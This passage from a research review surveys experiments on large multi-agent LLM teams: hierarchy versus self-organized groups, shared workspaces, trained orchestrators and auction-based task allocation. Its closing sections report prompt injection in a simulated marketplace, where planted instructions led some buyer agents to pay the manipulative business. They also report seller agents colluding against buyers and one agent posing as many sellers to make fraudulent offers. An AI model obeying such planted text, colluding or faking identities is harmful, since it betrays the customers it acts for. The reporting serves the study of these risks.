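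Cemri and colleagues tried to repair some of the systems, and one change to ChatDev raised its success rate by 9.4%. They also wrote clearer role definitions and reorganized how agents worked together, but found that such changes were not enough on their own. They did not expect better models to be enough either, because a badly organized group can fail even if its members are capable.

Their categories come from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of the failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps a private context. Other problems appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. This matters most when the agents belong to different companies.

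### A stronger model on the crafting problems

In *AutoSwarm*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) repeated the Plancraft comparison with GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, and added a managed team of their own design. A planning model first chooses the team for the task. Each piece of work has an owner, a specified result, conditions for accepting it and a reviewer, normally the owner's supervisor. No agent can build on a result until the reviewer accepts it, and rejected work goes back to its owner with comments.

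| Arrangement | Kim and colleagues, average of nine models | Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Independent | 17.0% | 70.1% |
| Decentralized | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Centralized | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| AutoSwarm | Not tested | 74.4% |

The three ordinary teams that exchange messages again did worse than a single agent, so coordination still hurt performance even with the stronger model. But independent agents went from the worst arrangement to the second best. The model may explain part of this improvement, but the way the agents' work was combined also changed. Li and colleagues' independent agents all acted in the same game, so one could carry on where another had left off, while Kim and colleagues joined separate answers together.

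AutoSwarm solved 87 of the 117 problems, while a single agent that was already well above the 45% threshold solved 71. Most of the gain seems to come from reviewing, since AutoSwarm solved only 72 problems without it. With reviews but without written requirements for each piece of work, it solved 82, the same as the independent agents. Li and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, so a difference of five problems could easily be chance, though a difference of 15 or 16 is less likely to be.

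The paper testing AutoSwarm does not report matching the number of tokens across systems. AutoSwarm may have done better partly because it used more of them, and removing the reviews probably also reduced computation. The same doubt applies to the paper's programming test, where AutoSwarm raised success by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. That test had 20 tasks, so the gain was two or three tasks per run.

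### From nine agents to thousands

Kim and colleagues tried larger teams with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralized teams gained little beyond five agents.

These peaks come from dividing a fixed budget. When a team grows from three agents to nine, each agent gets a third as many tokens. Companies that run thousands of agents increase the budget instead. In the Navier–Stokes search, the average agent wrote 13 million tokens, about 2,700 times the budget for a whole team in Kim and colleagues' study. The small experiments test whether to divide work that one agent could do alone, but a company that wants to build a browser in a week needs to know how to organize far more work than one agent could finish in that time.

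Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the number of turns, or exchanges in which an agent reasons and responds, grows with the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives 157 turns for 10 agents and about 400,000 for 1,000. There is little reason to trust it for 1,000 agents, though 400 turns per agent would be a serious obstacle if it held. The formula combines small teams with different arrangements, including some in which every agent can message every other, and a hierarchy needs far fewer links than that. None of Kim and colleagues' teams had one orchestrator under another, so their results don't show what is lost when instructions pass through several hand-offs.

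The lesson about divisibility probably carries over to larger teams, since adding agents cannot speed up steps that have to happen in order, but the results on mixing strong and weak models are less likely to. In centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored slightly higher than the reverse with models from all three companies: 21% against 19% for OpenAI, 42% against 37% for Anthropic and 23% against 18% for Google. Cursor's engineers had success with the opposite arrangement, an expensive planner directing cheap workers. The differences in the small teams are only two to five tasks out of 100. The work also differed, because Cursor's planner had to settle the structure of a database that every worker would build on, whereas an orchestrator has little to design when its workers are searching websites.

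## Experiments with groups that have no manager

The decentralized teams in the 260-configuration study worked by debate and had at most nine agents. In 2026, researchers tested other ways of organizing agents without a manager, in groups of up to 1,024. Some of these groups outperformed a managed one, but others could not reliably find the largest number in a list.

### Agents that choose their own roles

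Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, makes the most direct case against designed hierarchies. The study covers more than 20,000 configurations, with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business and technical assignments, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The four main protocols work as follows:

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work in parallel.
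- Sequential: agents work one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads everything its predecessors have finished, then chooses a role for itself or sits out.
- Broadcast: all agents announce the roles they intend to take. After reading the announcements, they make their final choices and do the work.
- Shared: all agents read a record of the roles taken on earlier tasks, then choose and work simultaneously, without seeing what the others are doing.

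| Protocol | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | Not reported |

Scores run from 0.25 to 1, and the eight-agent runs included harder tasks. With 16 agents, Sequential beat Coordinator by 14% using Claude and by about 12% using each of two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But Coordinator beat the two protocols that gave agents the most freedom by more than 25%. Agents under Shared duplicated one another's roles. Sequential's advantage therefore seems to come from agents reading finished work, and removing the manager without letting them do so lowered scores.

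The coordinator was also weak. It planned once, before the other agents had done any work, and the protocol gave it no later step to read, correct or combine their results. Cursor's planners receive a report on every task and can issue new tasks in response. A coordinator that saw the first few results before assigning the remaining roles might have closed much of the gap.

Dochkina also reports that weaker models do worse when agents choose their own roles. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude scored 3.5% higher with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%, which Dochkina takes as a sign that GLM-5 is worse at judging its own competence. Yet GLM-5 gained 12% under Sequential, where agents also choose their own roles. A weaker model may be able to choose its role well if it can see what other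 agents have finished. The evidence for a general ability threshold is thin because the test compared only one stronger model with one weaker one.

A language model graded every answer for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer long answers, and no human graded a sample to check.

The runs with 256 agents used only the simplest tasks, which involve one field and three to five steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. The larger group cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of its agents were idle. Performance did not drop as the group grew, but 64 agents had already come close to the maximum score, so these tasks left little room to show a benefit from adding more.

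Sequential would be hard to use with thousands of agents. If each of 1,000 agents took a minute, the last would finish after almost 17 hours. If each wrote 1,000 tokens, the last agent would have to read about a million tokens, and the group would read about 500 million in total. Dochkina suggests running agents in batches, which would shorten the wait, but the agents would still have to do most of the reading.

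### When each agent holds part of the answer

Dochkina's agents could all read the whole task, but *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data among 2 to 100 agents so that none could answer alone. In the easiest of its 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. The hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, may require data from every agent. Agents could send direct messages, broadcast to the whole group, or read and write shared files. A run succeeded only if every agent submitted the right answer.

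DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, succeeded in 61% of runs with two agents and 18% with 100. On the hardest tasks it never succeeded with 50 or more. Part of this decline has nothing to do with coordination, because the total amount of data grew with the group. Liu and colleagues measured this by giving all the data to a single agent. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model:

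| Shares of data | Easiest tasks, single agent | Easiest tasks, group | Hardest tasks, single agent | Hardest tasks, group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The single agent also got much worse, but it beat the group at every size.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the causes in about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. One agent had heard from only 28 of 100 agents when it answered 208, and the correct answer was 114. In 30%, agents ended with different answers, and in 29%, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs could have more than one of these faults. A harness could prevent many of the early submissions by counting the reports and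 rejecting any answer until all had arrived. It could also settle disagreements by a vote. In one run with 100 agents, 86 agreed on a number and the rest gave 11 others. The unanimity rule counts that run as a failure even if the 86 were right.

None of the three ways of communicating was best for every model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40%) and worst with shared files (32%). The other two models did best with direct messages and worst with broadcasts. Liu and colleagues conclude that shared files do worse in most cases, but they came last only for DeepSeek.

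Agents sometimes made one agent the leader without being told to. This suited the search for the largest number, where nearly all messages went to one agent. On the hardest tasks, having a leader made the group do worse because the leader had to process too much data. Liu and colleagues did not test a hierarchy with several layers. It would probably help with finding the largest number, since each agent in the middle would pass up just one candidate. It would help less with sorting, because the agent at the top would still need the full list.

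### Acting together in a survival game

Besides exchanging data, agents may have to act at the same time. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of three agents in a survival game called ALEM. Some of its tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time.

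Thirteen models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. Models that did better on ordinary tasks did not always do better on coordinated ones. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks but 4.2% for coordinated ones, while Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller model, earned 5.9% and 9.5%. Teams of different models scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordinated tasks than teams of identical models, but slightly higher on ordinary tasks.

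Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% without messages. Its agents used messages to propose shared targets, assign actions and agree on timing. The scores are low partly because the game is hard. Three of the researchers reached only 22% in a two-hour session on the hardest setting. Tessera and colleagues did not test whether adding a manager would help.

Simpler conflicts may not need discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents settled conflicts over goals without negotiating. With five of the seven models, they agreed on the first attempt more than nine times out of ten. Most of these conflicts involved only two agents. Agents using either of the two Llama models still took longer to reach their goals than agents following a simple greedy rule.

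### A shared workspace with 1,024 agents

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is the largest test of a group with no manager. It gave up to 1,024 agents prompts that differed only in an identification number. An agent looks for something that needs doing, posts a claim to a shared board, does the work on its own copy of the code, tests it, merges it into the main version and posts a summary. If two claims overlap, the agents settle it by direct message. A claim does not lock anything, so agents avoid the waiting that slowed Cursor's first design.

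Agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, though they could run the original to see how it behaved. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent passed 34% of the hidden tests, a group of 128 passed 51% and a group of 1,024 passed 55%. Across five programs, the average rose from 19% with one agent to 21% with eight and 29% with 128.

Zhan and colleagues ran every configuration for the same length of time, so those with more agents used more agent-hours. They started agents gradually, and that schedule gave the 1,024 agents about 4,800 agent-hours in total, compared with 700 for the 128 agents and six for the single agent. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents therefore took about seven times as many agent-hours for a gain of four percentage points. They tried 1,024 agents on only one program and never compared the design with a hierarchy.

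Agents in the larger groups developed some division of labor on their own. With 128 agents, they chose reviewers with relevant experience and returned to them later. With 1,024, several agents specialized in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work could contact several of these specialists, accept the first valid reply and cancel the other requests. This is close to a contract net, although nobody had designed one. It also gave agents alternatives when they needed code merged, whereas Cursor's single integrator had become a bottleneck.

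Cursor's agents had avoided hard tasks when nobody was in charge. Zhan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6, but their task was also easier to divide among agents. Any agent could compare the original program with the group's version and find something missing, so the group had less need for a planner to decide what to do next.

The board may limit further growth because every new entry goes to every other agent. Most entries can be up to 100 characters long, or about 25 tokens. If 1,024 agents each posted ten entries of that length, every agent would receive about 256,000 tokens, nearly all of the 272,000 it could read at once.

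### ScaleMAS: limited reading and ranking by citation

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a workspace designed to avoid this problem. Agents can publish findings, search them by topic and open particular ones, but they cannot message one another. A search returns a fixed number of results, each of limited length, so how much an agent reads depends on how often it searches, not on the size of the group.

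The next problem is to put good findings at the top. Each finding lists the earlier findings it builds on, and the software rejects it if a reference does not exist or the agent has not explained what the reference contributed. A finding starts with a weight s of zero. Each time a later finding cites it,

new s = s + α(1 − s)

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, three citations raise the weight to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. All weights also shrink a little at every step, so a finding that agents stop using sinks again. The search adds the weight to a score for how well the text matches the query. Poor work stays in the workspace, but few agents will see it unless others build on it. Agents see neither the author nor the weight.

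Qi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. In the third task below, agents look for 20 contradictions planted in software manuals.

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding facts across websites | 38.1% | 65.3% | Not reported |
| Mathematical proofs | 24.0% | 56.0% | Just under 60% |
| Finding contradictions | 4.1% | 29.4% | 50.9% |

Using more than 16 agents barely helped with the proofs, while every doubling of the group improved the search for contradictions. That search is easy to divide among agents, and its scoring also somewhat favored large groups because it didn't penalize false reports.

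Limiting what agents read made a large difference. On the web searches, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60% using about 20 million tokens per question, while sixteen agents that all read one shared context scored 26% using about as many tokens. Without ranking by citation, the eight agents' score fell to 41%.

About half of the gain came from giving each agent searchable notes rather than from cooperation. Four agents scored 38% on the web searches with no workspace, 47% when each could search only its own findings, and 55% with the shared workspace.

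The group also coped well with lost agents. When one agent failed at every step, the others did about as well as they would have without it. When each of eight agents missed four out of five steps at random, the group still solved 22% of the proofs, compared with 49% when nobody was absent. A system with one central coordinator lost more than half of its score when agents missed only one step in five. A harness could reduce this weakness by restarting the coordinator from saved notes. These tests covered agents that stopped working. An agent that publishes a convincing mistake could do more harm, because each citation moves the mistake up the search results.

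### Training agents to coordinate

All of these groups relied on prompts and software to organize models that nobody had trained for the purpose. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, instead used reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a reward. Four copies of one model work at the same time and can message one another whenever they choose. Nobody assigns roles. All four receive the same reward:

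R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 if none does. A team that succeeds with half its tokens earns 0.875. Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and training reinforces everything that the members of the better teams wrote, including their messages.

In the first task, each agent has one private number, and at least one agent must submit the full list in order. Training raised success from 2% to 93%. By the end, most teams used the same method, in which every agent broadcasts its number once and then reads the others. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct answer, success reached just 13%. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so many agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own. Agents with the same owner can therefore have conflicting interests if the owner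 rewards them separately.

In the second task, agents search for the exit of a branching maze, which is one of its 27 dead ends. Any agent can find the exit alone, so the group should be compared with the same number of agents searching independently. Jha and colleagues gave both groups equal training and the same token allowance per agent.

| Agents | Gain over independent agents (percentage points) |
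|---:|---:|
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The gain with four agents was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gain with six was. With eight or more, independent agents nearly always found the exit, so there was little room for messages to help. Messages might have helped larger groups in a harder maze.

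Reinforcement learning also contributed less here than on the number task. The agents first imitated scripted examples, in which searchers announced which branch they were taking and reported the ones they had finished. After imitation alone, they found the exit 85% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 90%. Without the examples, they found it only 14% of the time, no better than independent agents trained the same way.

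Jha and colleagues also tested the number task with more agents than the four used in training. The success rate fell to about 55% with eight agents. With 12, the trained teams were still 18 percentage points ahead of the alternatives, but all methods did poorly with 16 agents. Small losses compound as a group grows, as they do over the hand-offs in a hierarchy. If an agent receives each of the others' numbers 99% of the time, its chance of receiving them all is 97% in a group of four, 86% in a group of 16 and 37% in a group of 100. The same calculation helps to explain the failures in Liu and colleagues' larger groups, where every agent had to be right.

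Jha and colleagues used tiny models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each version once. They showed that models can learn to communicate usefully, but there is no evidence yet that such training would help a large model write software.

### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Reinforcement learning can also improve a hierarchy. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and found that most could not keep delegating coherently over many steps. DeepSeek-V3.1's plans closely matched the reference plans, but it completed only 30% of the tasks.

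The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models to act as orchestrators. Its paper *Kimi K2.5* describes how the orchestrator learns to divide a task and start up to 100 other agents, while the models behind those agents stay fixed. Keeping them fixed avoids having to work out which agent deserves credit for a good result. Untrained orchestrators often do the steps one after another even though they could delegate them, a problem Moonshot calls serial collapse.

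According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, a website about using language models, the orchestrator earns reward for starting agents in parallel, for subtasks that those agents complete, and for the quality of the final result. The reward for completed subtasks discourages it from starting agents with nothing useful to do. The Decoder reports that training emphasizes parallel work at first and quality later.

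Training also counts critical steps, the steps on the longest chain of work. If an orchestrator takes one step and then starts three agents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the total is 34 steps but only 21 are critical. Splitting the 20-step job would reduce the number of critical steps, but adding a fourth short job would leave it at 21. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that a later model, K2.6, can direct up to 300 agents and needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent in large searches. This makes the searches faster, though the total number of tokens may well be higher. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example, but notes that Moonshot has not released enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

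### Why these results conflict with those that favor hierarchy

Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared and how it defined success.

| Study | Compared with | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Dochkina | A manager who assigns roles once | Grade from a language model |
| Qi and colleagues | A coordinator whose agents report once, and other designs | Known answers, at similar computing cost |
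| Zhan and colleagues | Smaller groups and one agent | Hidden tests passed in six hours |
| Liu and colleagues | One agent with all the data | Every agent exactly right |
| Jha and colleagues | Independent agents (maze task) | At least one agent right |

Only two of these studies, one by Dochkina and one by Qi and colleagues, compared their groups with a managed one. In both, the manager had a single layer of agents and few chances to correct them. The results are good evidence against that kind of manager but provide little evidence about recursive planners like Cursor's.

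Adding agents raises the score on measures that need only one correct answer, but tends to lower it on measures that require every agent to be right.

The findings agree better when the tasks are similar. In the 260-configuration study, decentralized teams beat centralized ones at finding facts across websites, which is also where ScaleMAS did well. Agents can pursue different leads, and a fact is equally useful whichever agent finds it. A manager helps more when all the agents must follow the same decision, such as how a program stores dates. Zhan and colleagues' agents avoided some of these decisions because the original program already defined how theirs should behave.

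Two further studies support choosing the arrangement to fit the task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how many decisions a central agent left to the others, and found that the type of task and the information agents retained shaped the group's organization more than the initial configuration did. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a program that learned to pick a protocol for each task. The program beat all six fixed protocols, but in a controlled test where the best choice was known, which is rarely true of a new project.

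Differences between models explain some of the remaining conflict between these results. Cursor's engineers gave up on equal agents after trying models from late 2025, and Liu and colleagues used open models that were already behind the best ones. Zhan and colleagues had both a stronger model and a better workspace, so it is unclear which mattered to their success. To find out, someone would have to test a group with a shared workspace against a hierarchy of planners, using the same model, task and number of tokens for both.

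## Experiments with bidding and negotiation

Agents without a manager can often coordinate by reading what the others have finished. An auction is harder for them because each agent has to estimate its chance of success and its cost before starting a task.

### How well agents predict their own work

In April 2026, Fradkin and Krishnan ran a test with MarketBench, which uses 93 real software faults. They showed six models each fault's description and the tests a repair had to pass. Each model estimated its chance of fixing the fault in one attempt and how many tokens it would use.

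| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Share of ideal profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 3% |
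| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 13% |

The models succeeded about equally often, but the chances of success they stated ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models did better than always predicting the model's average success rate. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

Some of this error may come from the prompt, which described the task but apparently not the harness. The harness makes a large difference. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74% of the time in a harness where it could run tests and revise its work. In a simpler harness that accepted only a finished repair, it succeeded 48% of the time, even with a second try.

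The last column of the table comes from a simulated auction with one bidder at a time. A random price between $0 and $1 is drawn for each task, and the agent wins if its bid is below that price. It then receives the price if it succeeds and pays $2 if it fails. With a stated chance of success p, its break-even bid is

bid = [token cost + 2 × (1 − p)] / p

At Gemini's average stated chance, the bid is about 15 cents plus the cost of tokens. That bid should win about 85% of auctions, and Gemini won 84.6%. At GPT-5.2's average, the bid is about $1.16, which is higher than any possible price, and GPT-5.2 won only 5.4%.

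An ideal bidder that knew which tasks it would solve would have earned about 32 cents per task. The six models averaged 8.5 cents, or 26% of that. No real agent could know this in advance, so better calibration would close only part of the gap. Each auction had a single bidder, so the simulation leaves out the harm an overconfident agent does by taking work from a better one.

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. The models' average stated chance of success rose from 73% to 81%, close to their actual success rate of 79%, but their average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. The models had learned how often they succeed overall, but still could not predict well enough which tasks they would fail.

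In a live test on 50 tasks, the six models bid against one another, and if one failed a task, a different model could try it. This team solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24 with the same number of attempts. The team solved 27 when a single model assigned the tasks instead, but only 23 when the bidding was rerun. The two bidding runs differed by six tasks, which is more than the gap between bidding and central assignment. Any advantage over GPT-5.2 alone probably came from having different models available rather than from the bidding.

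Agents may be better at following a market's rules than at judging their own ability. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that mechanisms for pairing participants by their stated preferences worked more as intended with language-model agents than with people. But these mechanisms mainly require agents to report what they want, whereas bidding for a programming task requires an agent to know what it can do.

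### Correcting confidence before the auction

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, adjust the agents' estimates before using them:

1. A planner divides a question into at most four steps and merges those that are closely linked.
2. Each agent rates its confidence in a step from 0 to 1.
3. A program converts the rating into a probability p, based on how reliable such ratings were for similar questions in public benchmarks.
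4. The agent with the highest score, p^γ − β × cost, gets the step.
5. The system combines the results into an answer.

Here γ, which is at most 1, reduces the importance of small differences between high probabilities, and β sets how much cost matters. No money changes hands. Zhou and colleagues used two models for each benchmark and compared the auction with other ways of choosing between them, such as trained routers and cascades that try one model first and switch to another if the answer looks doubtful.

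| Benchmark | Better single model | Best other method | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 69.3% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 45.4% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
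| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 54.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used uncorrected confidence. Correcting the confidence improved the auction's results on all five. For Grok 4.1, the correction cut the average gap between stated and actual success from 22 percentage points to 2.

The auction added only 0.7 points to the MMLU-Pro score, or about 14 of 2,000 questions, which is less than it appears from the table. Dividing the questions into steps had already raised the score from 68.1% to 70.0%. Another 1.2 points came from updating the correction with the right answers, which a real project would rarely have. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

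The gain on SPIQA was larger because the two models had different strengths. Grok was better at finding the relevant material, and Qwen was better at difficult reasoning. The auction gave Grok 81% of the searches and Qwen 32% of the reasoning.

Each agent has to answer a short confidence question about each step. This takes little computation with two agents, but 10,000 agents and 10,000 steps would require 100 million questions, as many as the announcements in an unrestricted contract net. Zhou and colleagues suggest narrowing the candidates first. Raising β reduces the cost of the work itself. On MathVision, it increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 22% to 79%, while accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.1%.

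### An auction for the right to speak

An auction can also ration messages, as in *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where each agent holds part of the information needed for an answer. In every round, each agent drafts a message, and a small trained network predicts its value to the team. The bid is roughly this value divided by the message's length. The software then chooses the set of messages that has the highest total bid within the round's token allowance. Agents with less valuable messages send a summary, a few keywords or nothing. As in a Vickrey auction, a winner's payment is the value that others lose because it took part, and this payment lowers its reward during training.

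On school mathematics problems, the team using the auction scored 96.2% with 6.2 million tokens. A debating team scored 90.2% with 22 million, and the best rival method, which removes some of the links between agents, scored 95.8% with 7.5 million. A single agent scored 85.4% with 3.5 million, so the auction reduced the number of tokens a team used, but not to the level of a single agent.

Most of the benefit depended on good bids. When Fan and colleagues replaced the predicted values with a simple rule, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 84.3% to 75.8%, below the 82.1% that a single agent scored. They used an old GPT-4 model throughout, and newer models may waste fewer words even without an auction.

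### Buying and reselling a task

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents learn what to bid from their profits. An agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next bidder. Whoever finishes the task collects the reward. An agent that pays 50 cents, spends 2 cents on tokens and resells for 60 cents makes 8 cents. A small network attached to each language model learns to bid, while the language model stays unchanged.

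One experimental market had nine agents. Eight searched four private document collections, two agents to a collection, and the ninth wrote the answer. With a small Gemini model, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly at about 0.10 cents each. The same model working as a single agent scored 48.4% at 0.03 cents, and a stronger Gemini model scored 78.8% at 1.06 cents. The market's accuracy depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. With another standard learning method, it fell to 40.0%.

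On questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, a market of 13 agents did about as well as a single agent (85.0% against 84.8%) at about eight times the cost. Most of that cost came from a central model that rated each agent's relevance at every step, which is part of a planner's job.

These markets also need competition. Gemp and colleagues simulated a chain of translators, at first with one agent at each link. When winners paid their own bids, an agent with no rivals offered almost nothing. The agent before it could not cover its costs and dropped out, and eventually the market collapsed. With two agents per link, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents, all of them did. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in theory, that competition limits how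 much value an auction can lose when several bidders value a task highly.

Only one agent can work on a task at a time under this scheme. Thousands of agents could use it to do thousands of separate tasks, but not to finish one large project faster.

### Settling conflicts without discussion

Agents can resolve some conflicts without bidding or negotiating. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, agents moved around a grid, and each had to reach a different goal. They exchanged their rankings of the goals once. When several agents wanted the same goal, each used a shared list of distances to name independently the agent that should have it.

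The study compared this with a fixed rule that gives the goal to the agent with the lowest number. With Gemma 4 12B, one of the two best models, teams averaged 14.06 steps under the rule and 13.78 when the agents used their judgment. The best possible assignment took 13.17. Qwen2.5-VL made worse initial choices and had more than twice as many conflicts, and its teams averaged 18.13 steps under the rule and 15.37 with judgment. A fixed rule is therefore nearly as good when conflicts are few, and it needs no calls to a model. With only two to six agents and all the distances known, an ordinary program could also have found the best assignment directly. The study did not test open discussion.

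Agents do much worse when the facts do not favor one choice. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired agents that had agreed on nothing beforehand. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but she and Bob have not agreed on what it means. She can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a correct guess and a net score of 5.

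When agents haven't agreed on what the light means, the best choice is to show the animal, but many used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a lit lamp usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 took "dog" to be the natural meaning. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, showing the animal about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. Newer models were not reliably better.

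Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the cat-and-dog game, the agents now consistently chose the safe 5 points. The text reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

A rule fixed in advance, such as "on means cat", would have earned the full 10 points. A single owner can put such a rule in every agent's prompt, but companies whose agents meet for the first time need a common standard.

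### A marketplace with 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a building contractor, asks about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything requested, and benefits more when the price is lower.

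When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. With an ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than buying from the cheapest business that had the right items. But increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

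The agents also strongly favored the first offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Customers lost nothing in the test if the competing offers were equally good, but such agents would reward sellers for speed instead of price or quality. A harness could prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline, as a contract-net manager can when it waits for bidding to close.

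Some businesses tried to manipulate buyers with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors, or text written as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. The planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. These models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

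### Collusion, price wars and false identities

Sellers can also work together against buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a market that matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices in each round. Seller agents colluded sooner and more under pressure to increase profit, and less under regulatory oversight. Groups of sellers running on different models did not always collude less than groups sharing one model, so mixing models is not a dependable safeguard.

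In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), agents undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The study also examined a single agent that posed as many sellers, each making the same fraudulent offer in different words. False identities would undermine a system that relies on sellers' reputations, since an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulated a barter economy with mediation and added hostile agents to disrupt it. The experimenters improved the hostile agents' prompts over six versions. The attacks reduced the benefit from trade by 13.3%, but trading never collapsed.

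### How far bidding has scaled

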